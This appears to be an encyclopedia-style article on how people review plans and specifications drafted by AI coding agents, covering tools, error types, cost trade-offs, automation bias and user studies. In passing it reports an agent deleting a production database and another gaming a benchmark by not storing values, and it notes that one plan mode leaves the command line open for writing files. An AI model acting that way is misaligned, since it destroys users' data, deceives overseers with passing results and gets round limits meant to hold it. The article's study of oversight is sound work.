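# Human review of plans and specifications drafted by AI agents

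## How plan review works in agent tools

In plan review, an AI agent writes a document setting out what it is going to do, and a person reads it before the agent starts. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as an editor, a terminal or a browser. The document may be a plan, which lists the steps the agent intends to take for one task, or a specification (spec), which describes what the result must do and sometimes how the agent should build it. The review ends when the person approves the document, edits it or sends it back. Plan review is most developed in coding agents, which write and change software.

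### From request to finished code

Short requests leave most decisions open. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) gives the example of a developer who types "Add photo sharing to my app." The developer hasn't specified file formats, size limits, storage location or permissions, so an agent that starts coding at once has to guess. Piskala contrasts this with a four-sentence spec under which users can upload JPEG or PNG photos of up to 10 MB, the app stores them in Amazon's S3 cloud storage, only the uploader can delete a photo, and the app shrinks each photo to at most 1024 pixels a side.

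Suppose the agent writes that spec itself, as it now does in many tools. It first reads the existing code without changing anything, and may ask the developer a few questions. Then it drafts the spec. The developer reads the draft, perhaps raises the size limit, and approves it. The agent waits for this approval before it splits the work into tasks, edits the files and runs the tests. At the end someone, often the agent again, compares the finished code with the spec.

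The main reason to review a plan before the agent writes code is that mistakes are easier to fix at that stage. OpenSpec's *Reviewing a Change*, a user guide for a toolkit that manages plans and specifications, says that a wrong turn takes almost no effort to fix in a one-paragraph plan but a lot in 300 lines of code. The guide allows about two minutes for reading the plan, and admits that this is the review people skip.

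### The step in current tools

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers this step as plan mode. In December 2025, Ronacher (2025) found that plan mode was mostly a short predefined prompt. The editing tools were still available, and written instructions kept the model from using them. Claude Code now blocks edits more firmly. According to Anthropic's documentation, it refuses edits to source files until the user approves a plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass all permission checks.

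Plan mode is optional, and new sessions don't normally start in it. Since version 2.1.283, released in late September 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode, where the agent begins work immediately and a second model, the classifier, reviews its actions. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, though the agent still asks them when the prompt calls for it. A developer who wants a plan first can press Shift+Tab until plan mode appears, type /plan before the request, or make plan mode the project's default in a settings file. When the default changed, developers were arguing over whether plan mode was "dead"; Aleinikov (2026) answered in *Claude Code Modes Compared* that it was just no longer the usual first step. The new default is slightly at odds with Anthropic's advice to engineering teams. Its *The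 AI-Native SDLC playbook*, from August 2026, has a lesson titled *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, which tells engineers to revise the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could build from it.

Other coding agents have modes much like plan mode. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes one that the user can switch on and that the agent can also enter unprompted when a task looks ambiguous. Google built one into its terminal agent, Gemini CLI, which Antigravity CLI replaced for unpaid and Google One users in June 2026.

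Kiro, a development environment from Amazon, splits the review across three files. In its *Requirements-First Workflow*, Kiro first turns the prompt into requirements.md, which contains user stories and acceptance criteria, the conditions the result must meet to count as correct. The criteria follow a fixed sentence form, such as "when a user submits an email address that already exists, the system shall display a given error." The user checks for missing cases and confirms. Kiro then writes design.md, which covers the architecture, data models and testing strategy, and after another review it writes tasks.md, the list of coding steps. If the user chooses the *Quick Spec* mode instead, Kiro asks about scope, constraints and edge cases at the start, then produces all three files without stopping for approval, so nobody reviews the requirements before the design is written.

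Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, works with many different agents and gives each stage its own command. GitHub's launch post, *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), describes a process in which the developer supplies a high-level prompt and the agent generates the full spec. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* now sets out two routes. The shorter one, for smaller features, runs from spec to technical plan to task list to code, and a final command compares the code with the documents and adds tasks for whatever is missing. The full route adds three more checks. One command prompts the user to clarify underspecified points, another generates a checklist on the quality of the requirements for the reviewer to tick, and a third looks for conflicts across the documents. If any boxes are still empty, the coding command prompts the user for confirmation before it proceeds. On the shorter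 route, the only checklist is a built-in one, maintained by the same command that drafts the spec.

OpenSpec has the least strict review process of these tools. In OpenSpec's *Quickstart*, the user asks for a change and the agent creates a folder containing proposal.md, which gives the reason and scope, a set of testable requirements, a design file if the change needs one, and tasks.md. The agent then waits for the user to type the next command. *Editing & Iterating on a Change* states that the tool has no approval gate and no locked planning phase. The user can edit any file at any time, even during coding.

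### What the reviewer can answer

The buttons and keys differ, but the answers come down to four.

| Answer | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Approve | In Gemini CLI, a message that the user approved the plan, and the new permission setting. In Claude Code, leave to start editing, under the permission mode that the chosen answer names. |
| Edit | The altered document. Claude Code opens the plan in the user's text editor with Ctrl+G; in Kiro and OpenSpec the user can change the files directly. |
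| Comment | Remarks tied to a place in the draft. xAI's agent takes comments on a line or a range of lines; Google's Antigravity takes them on the plan as on a shared document. |
| Reject | The user's feedback, if there is any. The agent stays in plan mode and revises. Quitting, in xAI's agent, turns plan mode off instead. |

An agent usually learns something about what the person wanted from a rejection, but almost nothing from an approval. According to Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools*, the output on approval contains the fact of approval and the new setting, but not whether the person read the plan or which parts they read. Spec Kit and OpenSpec may have no separate approval step, since the user moves on by typing the next command. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, Shift+Tab, which switches modes everywhere else, approves the plan if the user presses it at the approval prompt. Google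 describes the Antigravity agent as taking in comments while it goes on working, so comments need not pause the work.

OpenSpec advises users to start the coding in a fresh chat session, because agents build better with a clean context (the text a model has in front of it as it works). Claude Code has an optional setting that adds a choice to approve the plan and clear the planning conversation. In both cases, the agent writes the code from the plan, without the conversation that produced it. If the developer mentioned that the photos were for family albums and the plan left that out, the agent won't have that information when it writes the code.

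### Plan review and action approval

Plan review is easy to confuse with action approval because both show a prompt and wait for a person to answer. A person reviewing a plan decides whether it describes the right thing to build, while a person approving an action decides only whether a single command or file edit may go ahead while the agent is already working.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found action approval, which they call runtime approval, in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. They report that one request to restructure an app's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code. They also found no production system in which a model checked the agent's actions against the user's request. That finding is already dated, because the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode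 does something similar by default. It blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. But it judges each action separately, so it would probably allow a series of ordinary file edits that builds the wrong kind of photo sharing.

xAI keeps the two decisions apart, so that a user who has switched on automatic approval of every action still gets the plan to review. Claude Code joins them in one prompt. The answer "Yes, and use auto mode" accepts the plan and hands most later decisions on single actions to the classifier, while a second answer accepts the plan and leaves the user to review each edit. Anthropic presents the first arrangement as the direction of travel, away from watching the agent's edits and toward reviewing documents after longer stretches of unsupervised work. That puts more weight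 on the plan, because a person who no longer sees the edits has few other chances to notice a misreading before the code is finished.

Neither kind of approval fully restricts what the agent can do. For example, xAI's plan mode blocks the editing tools but not the command line, which an agent can still use to write to files.

### How much authority a spec has over the code

An approved spec can constrain the code loosely or strictly. Piskala, who wants the spec rather than the code to define what software should do, distinguishes three degrees of strictness.

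In spec-first development, someone writes the spec before the code, to guide the first version. After that, the team may throw the spec away or let it go out of date. A plan in Claude Code is normally this kind of spec.

In spec-anchored development, the team keeps the spec for the life of the software and changes the two together. Tests derived from the spec fail when the code departs from it. OpenSpec tends toward this approach, since finishing a change merges its requirements into a permanent set of specs. If the code and spec disagree before the merge, the user can correct whichever is wrong. Anthropic's playbook lesson treats a plan somewhat like such a spec. Engineers commit the approved plan.md alongside the code, check the eventual change against it, and update it whenever the work departs from it.

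In spec-as-source development, people edit only the spec and a tool generates all the code. Car makers already produce some of their software this way. Their engineers model control systems in Simulink and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. The company Tessl is trying to extend the method to software in general. Piskala thinks spec-anchored work suits most production systems, and limits spec-as-source to fields where people have good reason to trust the generator.

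The more the code depends on the spec, the longer an error in an approved draft lasts. Under a spec-first approach, the error enters the first version of the code, and a later code change can remove it. Under spec-as-source, the error returns each time the tool regenerates the code, until somebody corrects the spec.

### The errors a draft can hold

Researchers in requirements engineering, the study of how people work out what software should do, have long sorted defects in specifications into ambiguities, inconsistencies and omissions. A slightly different division, based on who can find each error, is more useful for plan review.

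One kind of flaw is an infeasible step, which the agent cannot carry out as written. In Anthropic's sample plan for a page that shows customers the state of their insurance claims, the page must store and reuse results because an existing service accepts only 50 requests per second. A plan that missed this limit could read just as smoothly, but the page could then fail under load. Either a test or an engineer who knows the service can catch this problem.

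Another is the assumption presented as fact. Breaux and Singhal (2026) point out in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* that when a model generates scenarios from user stories, it can add assumptions the stories never stated, such as what data exists and how one piece depends on another. If the agent had written the photo spec, the line about S3 might be one of these, even though it reads like a decision somebody made. A reviewer can often check it by looking at the code or asking a colleague.

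Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. According to OpenSpec, a missing case is the most valuable thing a reviewer can catch. Piskala's photo spec is an example, though Piskala presents it as detailed enough for code that matches the developer's intent. It covers uploading, storage, deletion and size, but not who may see the photos, even though the purpose of the feature is to share them.

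An agent can also misread the developer's intent. If the developer wanted private albums for families and the agent drafted a public feed, every requirement in the draft could still be clear, testable and feasible. According to OpenSpec's guide, this error usually appears as a proposal that solves "a slightly different problem" from the one the user asked about.

Only the person who made the request can settle whether the agent has misread it, because the wording fits both readings. Another engineer or model may suspect a misreading and ask, but can't settle the question by studying the request more closely. Wang and colleagues make the general point that some ambiguities come from information missing from the prompt, which no model can supply. Automatic checks between documents do not help much either. Spec Kit's consistency command compares the spec, the plan and the task list, but these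 will agree if all three are based on the same misreading.

The requester can misjudge a plan. Breaux and Singhal describe tacit knowledge, which people hold but do not pass on because they do not realise they have it or cannot easily put it into words. A developer may realise that the albums were meant to be private only after reading a draft that makes them public. The reviewer may also be someone other than the requester. In the playbook lesson, a technical lead or an architect approves the changes that an organisation classes as higher risk. That person is well placed to find an infeasible step but may have to ask what the request meant.

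## What a reviewer can catch, and how approval can fix the goal

Suppose an administrator tells an agent that manages a company's user accounts to "remove inactive accounts." The agent looks at the user directory and drafts a plan. It takes "inactive" to mean that nobody has logged in for 90 days, and "remove" to mean delete. The administrator only wanted to block the accounts of people who have left the company.

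The agent's reading is plausible. Microsoft's *How to detect and investigate inactive user accounts* gives 90 to 180 days as a reasonable window in many organisations, with allowance for people who have a good reason not to sign in, such as a vacation. A security guide on STIG Viewer (2025) calls for organisations to disable accounts after 35 days without activity. Google waits two years before it counts a personal account as inactive, and exempts accounts that hold a gift card balance or pay for a current subscription. The word "remove" is just as ambiguous. Microsoft's ready-made workflow for inactive users, as it appears in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), also starts from 90 days, but it disables accounts rather than deleting them. An administrator who knows that workflow would recognise the number in the plan and could easily overlook the verb.

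### Three conditions for a catch

A reviewer catches a misreading only if it is visible in the document and they read that passage and recognise the error. Most misreadings can get through even if none of these steps has a terrible success rate, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an agent misreads 20 out of 100 requests, and 60% of those misreadings, or 12, are visible in the plan. If reviewers read the relevant passage in 60% of those cases, they see about 7 misreadings, and if they recognise 70% of those, they catch about 5. The other 15 go ahead with a person's approval.

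Even a reviewer who read every word and recognised every error would catch only 12 of the 20 misreadings, because the other 8 aren't visible in the document. The agent could include more detail, but the reviewer would then have more to read. If the added detail made 90% of the misreadings visible, but reviewers read the relevant passage only 35% of the time because of the length, they would catch about 4, one fewer than before.

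In the accounts example, the administrator can see the misreading if the plan contains a line such as "delete every account with no login in the last 90 days." If the plan just repeats "remove inactive accounts," the agent will decide what that means when it writes the code, and the administrator has nothing to object to. The plan may also say explicitly that accounts will be deleted but not mention people on long leave, in which case the administrator can see the first error in the plan but not the second.

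Whether a reviewer reads the right line depends partly on how long the plan is. When developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) had too much information to review, they spot-checked it by glancing over outputs, rationales and summaries of changes. They were checking finished work, but an administrator given a six-page plan could well do the same and might miss the deletion line.

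A person can read the right words and still fail to recognize a problem. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the developer Alexey Grigorev describes a cleanup during which Claude Code displayed a message that it would run "terraform destroy". Terraform is a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Grigorev read the message and thought it logical that Terraform should remove resources it had created. He understood the command but was wrong about which resources it covered. The description the agent was using also included his live course platform, and the command deleted the platform's database. This was a case of action approval, but a reviewer could make the same mistake about a line in a plan.

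Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give a general reason why recognition is hard. People can often judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind it. In their example, a company doesn't realise it wants a person to approve refunds until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Likewise, an administrator might accept "no login for 90 days" as a rule, but object immediately on seeing a colleague on parental leave in the list of accounts it covers.

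### When a review is worth its cost

A review takes time whether or not it finds anything. Let m be the chance that the agent has misread the request, and c the chance that review catches the misreading. E is the cost of fixing it before execution, L the cost of fixing it afterwards, and R the cost of the review. Without review, misreadings cost m × L on average. With review, the average cost is R + m × (c × E + (1 − c) × L), since the reviewer fixes the caught ones early and somebody has to fix the rest late. The second figure is lower than the first when

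m × c × (L − E) > R.

With the invented numbers above, m is 0.2 and c is about 0.25, so m × c is 0.05. A five-minute review then makes up for its time only if a late fix takes at least 100 minutes longer than an early one. For the two-minute reading that OpenSpec's guide allows, the threshold is 40 minutes, provided it still catches a quarter of the misreadings. The formula counts only misreadings, so a review is worth more than this if it also finds steps that won't work, and less if the reviewer sends back good plans.

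The condition resembles a standard one in decision theory. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent compares the utility it expects from acting now with the utility it expects after hearing the answer to a question, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) adds that uncertainty should matter most when mistakes do more harm, which is why m and L − E are multiplied here. Plan review differs from a question because the administrator first has to find the agent's choice, which may be on page three of the plan. If the agent instead asks "delete or disable?", the administrator has to think about exactly that point, so c is close to 1 for that ambiguity and R is a few seconds. However, in *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, agents made few requests for clarification when the constraints were unclear.

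When one person oversees several agents, R also includes more than reading time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as something that many tasks share, so an agent that looks up missing information leaves the person free to help with another task. By that reasoning, if an administrator spends five minutes on the accounts plan while two other agents wait for answers, R should include the delay to those agents' tasks as well as the five minutes.

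L is lower when the agent can redo the work quickly. Suppose the administrator had asked for a page that lists inactive accounts, and the agent could build it in ten minutes. The quickest way to find a misreading might be to let the agent build the page and then look at it. Fixing the page afterward would take about ten minutes of the agent's time and one more sentence from the administrator. Since 0.05 × 10 minutes is half a minute, any longer review would lose time on average.

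Irreversible actions raise L, sometimes suddenly. An administrator has 30 days to restore an account deleted from Microsoft's directory with all its properties, according to Microsoft's *Restore or remove a recently deleted user*. Then permanent deletion begins, and nobody can stop it. A misreading discovered on day 29 can be fixed with a few clicks and an apology, but by day 31 the account is lost. People whose accounts are deleted by mistake under the 90-day rule are the least likely to complain in time, because they aren't trying to log in. Grigorev was luckier. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup including its database and snapshots* reports that the database held 2.5 years of records and that Amazon's support staff helped restore them within about a day.

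Because of this difference, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to reversible actions when nobody is available to settle an open question, and they want explicit approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The cost condition supports this rule. If the administrator changes "delete" to "disable" in the accounts plan, L falls so far that the rest of the plan needs much less scrutiny.

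### Automation bias and anchoring

A reviewer's chance of catching a problem depends on their state of mind as well as on the document. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The usual definition, which comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues and which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, repeats, covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as the administrator does by accepting deletion because the plan proposes it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The administrator would make that error by not thinking of staff on leave because the plan doesn't mention them.

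*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the drop but didn't prevent it. The AI product was simulated, and the review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

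In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the better parallel to omissions in a plan, some participants prescribed drugs with software that was supposed to warn them of errors. When the software gave no warning, they missed 28.7% more errors than participants who worked without it. A reviewer who expects the agent to have listed every risky point is relying on it in much the same way, although a plan is not an alarm system.

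The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. In most plan-review tools, a reviewer can approve a plan with one key, but to correct it they have to work out what is wrong and write it down.

Anchoring is a different tendency, in which people adjust a given figure or draft but usually stay too close to it. In the accounts example, the administrator might change 90 days to 120 and feel that the plan has had a proper review, without asking whether the agent should delete anything. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (2026), the developer Roland Leth reports tightening and fixing what is in the plan while its overall shape stays as the model set it in the first few seconds. In an experiment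 on scientific writing, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors on average made fewer edits when the abstract they were given was AI-generated, though authors with doctorates made more. Fewer edits may just mean better drafts, so this is weak evidence of anchoring.

A long document in an even tone may strengthen both tendencies. Leth complains that a considered choice and an arbitrary one sound the same in a plan. "Delete" may be the agent's guess and "90 days" the company's written policy, but the wording doesn't show the administrator which to question. Length may also make reviewers more confident than they should be. In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve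 accuracy.

The evidence on whether length also hides errors is thinner. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge 15 AI-written answers to reasoning questions, seven of which contained planted errors. By their model's estimate, people spotted the wrong answer 25% of the time when it was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. The margins of error are wide, and with only two or three wrong answers at each length, a couple of hard questions could produce the whole pattern. The longest answer had only 150 words, far fewer than many plans.

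There is even less evidence that a plan's tone affects reviewers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it is plausible that fluent, assured text makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies the review found had tested this directly. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared styles of explanation and found no evidence that style had much effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. More direct evidence would have to come from studies of people reading agents' plans, and researchers have begun to measure how much people trust flawed plans.

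Practical advice on reviewing plans goes beyond the evidence, which is reasonable because the advice is easy to follow. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) tells users not to approve a plan just because it is long or confident, and to comment on specific weaknesses. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* addresses the even tone that can hide guesses in a plan. It warns that asking an agent to "write requirements" usually produces "polished fog", and suggests asking for the smallest spec that another agent could safely build from, with assumptions and open questions included. A plan for the accounts job that included the line "Assumption: remove means delete" would show the reviewer that the agent was guessing what "remove" meant.

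### The lock-in argument

Lock-in occurs when an approved document replaces the person's original wish as the standard for later work. According to the lock-in argument, this makes a misreading that the reviewer missed worse than one that nobody looked for.

The draft first settles what the request left open. Two terms in the administrator's three-word request were vague, and the plan gives each a specific meaning. Krentsel and colleagues classify an invented requirement as a form of hallucination, because the agent acts as if someone had asked for it.

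Approval covers the whole document, including passages the reviewer never read, because the agent can't tell from the approval which ones those were. The handbook warns that approval isn't blanket permission for any method, but it also advises users to review a plan like a contract, and signing a contract binds people even to the clauses they skipped.

Next, the agent derives the code and the tests from the plan. One test might create an account whose last login was 91 days ago, run the job and check that the account is gone. Piskala says a passing test of this kind gives false confidence, because it shows only that the software matches the spec, and if the spec is wrong, the code will be wrong too. This happened to Leth with an app called Reckon. The agent proposed how to handle a situation that the app's screens made impossible, and supplied a test for it. Leth accepted the premise and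 settled the same question three times, in different forms, before going back and dropping the premise. The test had passed every time because it was based on the same premise.

Krentsel and colleagues point out that additional reviewers can share the plan's blind spots if they work from the same requirements and context. Even a formal proof would only show that the accounts job deletes exactly the accounts the plan tells it to delete.

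Finally, once a plan is approved, an objection to it counts as a proposed change. When the administrator finds out what happened, the code matches the plan, the tests pass and the approval is on record, so officially nothing is broken. Under Piskala's rules, a team that finds a mismatch between code and spec may correct either one, but the spec remains the authority. In one of Piskala's case studies, the company changed a wrong scenario only with its stakeholders' explicit agreement. Some developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* judged the quality of the agent's output by how good its plan seemed. People may also be slower to question a line labeled "requirement", and the agent may treat an approved plan as settled.

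The steps up to the tests follow fairly directly from how the tools work, but the last one depends on the people involved. An administrator working alone can type "I meant disable," and nobody will bring up the approval. If a contractor wrote the job, or another team now depends on it, somebody probably will mention it.

If lock-in is real, the cost condition favors review too much. In the invented example, review saves L − E on each of the 5 misreadings it catches, but it also adds work to correcting each of the 15 it misses. Because it misses three for every one it catches, the gain disappears once the extra work per missed misreading reaches a third of L − E, even if the review itself takes no time. Nobody has measured this extra work, but at these rates it needn't be large to cancel the gain.

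One reply is that people can revise an approved document. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, makes this a rule. When the code and reality diverge, the team fixes the prompt before updating the code.

This is a good answer to the charge that approval makes an error permanent, but it doesn't explain as well how anyone finds the error. The tests that would normally catch it are based on the document, so they pass. The evidence has to come from outside the document, for instance from an employee who returns from leave and can't log in. Krentsel and colleagues build their method around such evidence. They want an outer loop in which people revise the requirements whenever they reject what the deployed software does. That works well when the error is a badly sorted list, but poorly when the software has permanently deleted accounts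 on day 31.

The other reply is that the agent has to settle on an interpretation even without a plan. It then decides what "remove" means in a line of code that the administrator may never open. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the spec as the one artifact that developers can review before any code exists. *AM-Bench* found that agents rarely ask about unclear constraints, so an agent working without a plan will often guess without telling the administrator.

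Catching errors is the best reason to have plans, but an error that gets past review is harder to dispute once it is in an approved plan. Without a plan, the administrator's request is the only statement of the goal, so the administrator can object that the work isn't what they asked for. An approved plan adds a second, more precise statement that the administrator has agreed to. Teams could keep most of the plan's benefit and avoid some of this lock-in by storing the original request beside the plan and marking which lines were the agent's own assumptions. Some tools make this harder by clearing the planning conversation on approval.

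### The case for the spec as the authority

Some people make a serious argument for giving the spec more authority. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) starts from an experiment in which a language model wrote a 926-word spec for a coding agent. Claude Code, told only to implement the spec in a single Python file, produced a working agent that needed no manual edits. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same spec and instruction, and it implemented itself. He checked both programs by hand and found that they satisfied the spec.

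If an agent can rebuild a program from its spec at any time, the program is disposable but the spec lasts. Monperrus calls the spec "the true focus of correctness." The next model update may replace code that an engineer has carefully reviewed, whereas an error in the spec comes back with every regeneration. So people should focus on reviewing the spec, which is also far shorter than the code. Monperrus reckons that one engineer can audit the 926-word spec in under five minutes, and suggests a ceiling of 1,500 words or 15 minutes. As an example at industrial scale, Monperrus points to a team of three to seven engineers who built a million lines of code in five months with OpenAI's Codex, writing none of it by hand. They treat their documentation, rather than the code, as the reference.

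This reverses part of the lock-in argument, because a known error is easier to fix when the spec is authoritative and the agent can easily regenerate the code. The administrator who wants "disable" changes one word in the spec, and the agent regenerates the code and tests to match. Without an authoritative spec, somebody would have to find every place where the code relies on the old meaning. An authoritative spec also gives people who disagree one short text to argue over. In Piskala's case study of a company that makes project management software, developers and product managers argued over what "done" meant until they wrote scenarios to settle it.

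The experiment shows that agents can implement a short spec faithfully. A model wrote that spec, and success meant that the programs matched it, so the experiment didn't test whether a spec matches what somebody wanted. To check the spec itself, Monperrus suggests having two engineers or two models implement it independently. If the results behave differently, the spec is ambiguous. This would catch a plan that repeats "remove inactive accounts" if one agent deletes the accounts and the other disables them.

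This check would miss the same plan if both agents happened to delete. Teaching slides from UT Austin report a small trial in which six agents built software from the same vague description and ran it on the same sequence of 22 events. Shared conventions led the builds to agree, but the slides note that agreement did not define correctness. Once the spec reads "delete after 90 days," every implementation will converge because the wording is clear.

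Monperrus also advises treating any behaviour that the spec doesn't describe as intentionally undefined. This is a sensible discipline for the writer, but it assumes the writer has thought of everything that matters. Krentsel and colleagues cite an agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under each name. The agent made the store about six times faster by not storing the values, since the benchmark used predictable ones that it could regenerate. Nobody had written down that the store must keep the values it is given, and the researchers admit that they hadn't thought of this requirement.

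The case is strongest for specs that are short and complete. Monperrus says it's an open question whether the method scales to specs of 10,000 words or more, and mentions one of about 34,900 words from the company StrongDM. At the reading rate behind the 15-minute limit, that spec would take nearly six hours to review. Specs can be complete in a few narrow fields. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where one line can state the exact output required for every pair of inputs. But deciding which accounts a company no longer needs depends on who is on leave, who is coming back, and other facts the administrator may not think to mention.

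## Experiments on people checking agents' plans and work

The most direct test of plan review so far is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an AI assistant that drafted plans for everyday tasks, such as booking flights or exchanging currency, and then carried them out. Three of the six plans were flawed. Most participants trusted the flawed plans, at about the same rate as the good ones.

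### Trust in flawed plans

The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before execution, while others had to take it as drafted. Within each of these groups, some could approve, correct or replace each action during execution, while the rest had to let the assistant run. The researchers recruited everyone online, put 60 to 64 people in each of the four resulting groups, and gave them all the same six tasks in random order. They paid a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The banks and airlines were simulated, so mistakes had no real consequences beyond a lost bonus.

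After the planning stage, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, including the edited ones. A 5 meant that the plan covered all the requirements and gave all the necessary details. For one person and one plan, calibrated trust (CT) is then

CT = 1 if the person trusts a plan rated 5, or distrusts a plan rated below 5;
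CT = 0 otherwise.

A group's score is the average of its members' scores. If nobody edited a flawed plan, a score of 0.10 means that 10% of the group distrusted it and 90% trusted it.

| Task | Plan as drafted | Calibrated trust, all groups | Plan rating before and after editing | Correct results without editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two trades in one step | 0.11–0.27 | 2.0, then 2.3–2.4 | 0% |
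| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 3.0, then 2.9 | 72–78% |
| TV repair | A last step that matches no available action | 0.03–0.10 | 3.0, then 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% |
| Alarms | Sound | 0.80–0.97 | 5.0, then 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% |
| Flights | Sound | 0.82–0.90 | 5.0, then 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 0.75–0.85 | 5.0, then 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% |

In the two groups that couldn't edit, participants trusted sound and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time on average, so the high scores on the sound plans don't show that people could tell the two apart. Calibrated trust over the whole experiment averaged 0.50, which is what someone in those two groups would score by trusting every plan unread. The figures don't show whether participants missed the flaws or never looked for them. One participant found the planning hard and "mostly left the default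 plans (they looked fine)".

The currency task is the clearest case. The request was for two trades, but the plan put both under one main step. The assistant took exactly one action per main step, as the tutorial had explained, so it made the first trade and dropped the second. In the groups without plan editing, all 127 attempts failed, yet at least 80% of the people in each group had trusted the plan.

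Trusting the credit card plan was less of a mistake. The request gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for finding the rest, but roughly three quarters of the unedited runs still ended correctly. People who trusted the plan were often right about the outcome, which is what they were asked about. By contrast, the plan for the trip to Japan was rated 5, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Calibrated trust therefore measures agreement with the researchers' rating of the plan, which is not quite the same as predicting what the assistant will do.

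### What editing did

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved the currency plan a little. Some people split its overloaded step in two, and 10% to 13% of runs then made both trades. Editing made no significant difference to the credit card plan, but it made the repair plan and all three sound plans worse. The largest drop was on the alarm task, where correct results fell from 95% and 89% in the groups that used the plan as drafted to 75% and 82% in the groups that could edit it.

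It isn't clear why people damaged good plans. They may have cut details that the assistant needed. They deleted steps 394 times, more than twice as often as they added them, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. The bonus and the editing buttons may also have led people to think they should change the plans.

Here the average plan was slightly worse after people edited it, and the earlier condition for a worthwhile review doesn't account for this kind of damage. Editing also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and it lowered people's confidence in the plan without making their trust better calibrated.

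Checking each action during execution helped more reliably, though only the trip to Japan showed a clear gain. The error there arose during execution, when the assistant picked one of several itineraries, so reviewing the plan could not have caught it. Among people who took the plan as drafted, correct results rose from 6% to 23% when they could approve or change each action.

### Finding errors and recognising a misreading

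He and colleagues measured whether people find errors in a plan. They did not measure whether people recognise that an agent has misread what they want, because participants did not make their own requests. The researchers supplied each request, including account numbers and dates, and displayed it above the plan.

All three flawed plans also more or less matched the request. The currency plan listed both trades with the right amounts, and the repair plan included booking a technician for the right television at the right hour. The faults were poorly grouped steps, a missing detail and an unnecessary step. Someone checking only whether the assistant had understood the request would have been right to approve the currency plan. By contrast, the plan to delete inactive accounts could be well formed and complete and still be wrong.

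One of the sound plans was for a request that mentions an important meeting "next Wednesday" and then asks for flights to Amsterdam and back tomorrow. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, the traveller will miss the meeting. A person who really had the meeting would probably question the date. The participants had no meeting, so they could only compare the plan with the text, and by that standard a plan for tomorrow deserved its score of 5.

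It is unclear which way this gap biases the results. People might check a plan more carefully if it were for their own trip and their own money, and they would know things about the trip that no task description contains. But the participants had the full request in front of them and could compare it with the plan line by line, while people checking a plan for themselves have to compare it with what they want, which they may not have fully worked out. So the 87% can't be treated as either a lower or an upper bound for cases where the agent misreads the user's intent.

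The assistant is also dated. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations behind the models in current agents, and it could take only one action for each main step of a plan. Current agents can take many actions per step, so they would be unlikely to lose a trade because of how a plan was numbered. The finding about people may well still hold, but nobody has repeated the experiment with the kinds of error that newer agents make.

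### Plans for writing tasks and puzzles

In the closest newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o wrote the plans, and the researchers had it insert one content error (a wrong step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps) into each of three of them. They designed the errors to resemble ones a model might make by misinterpreting the task or reasoning incompletely, so the errors are closer to misread intent than a badly numbered step is.

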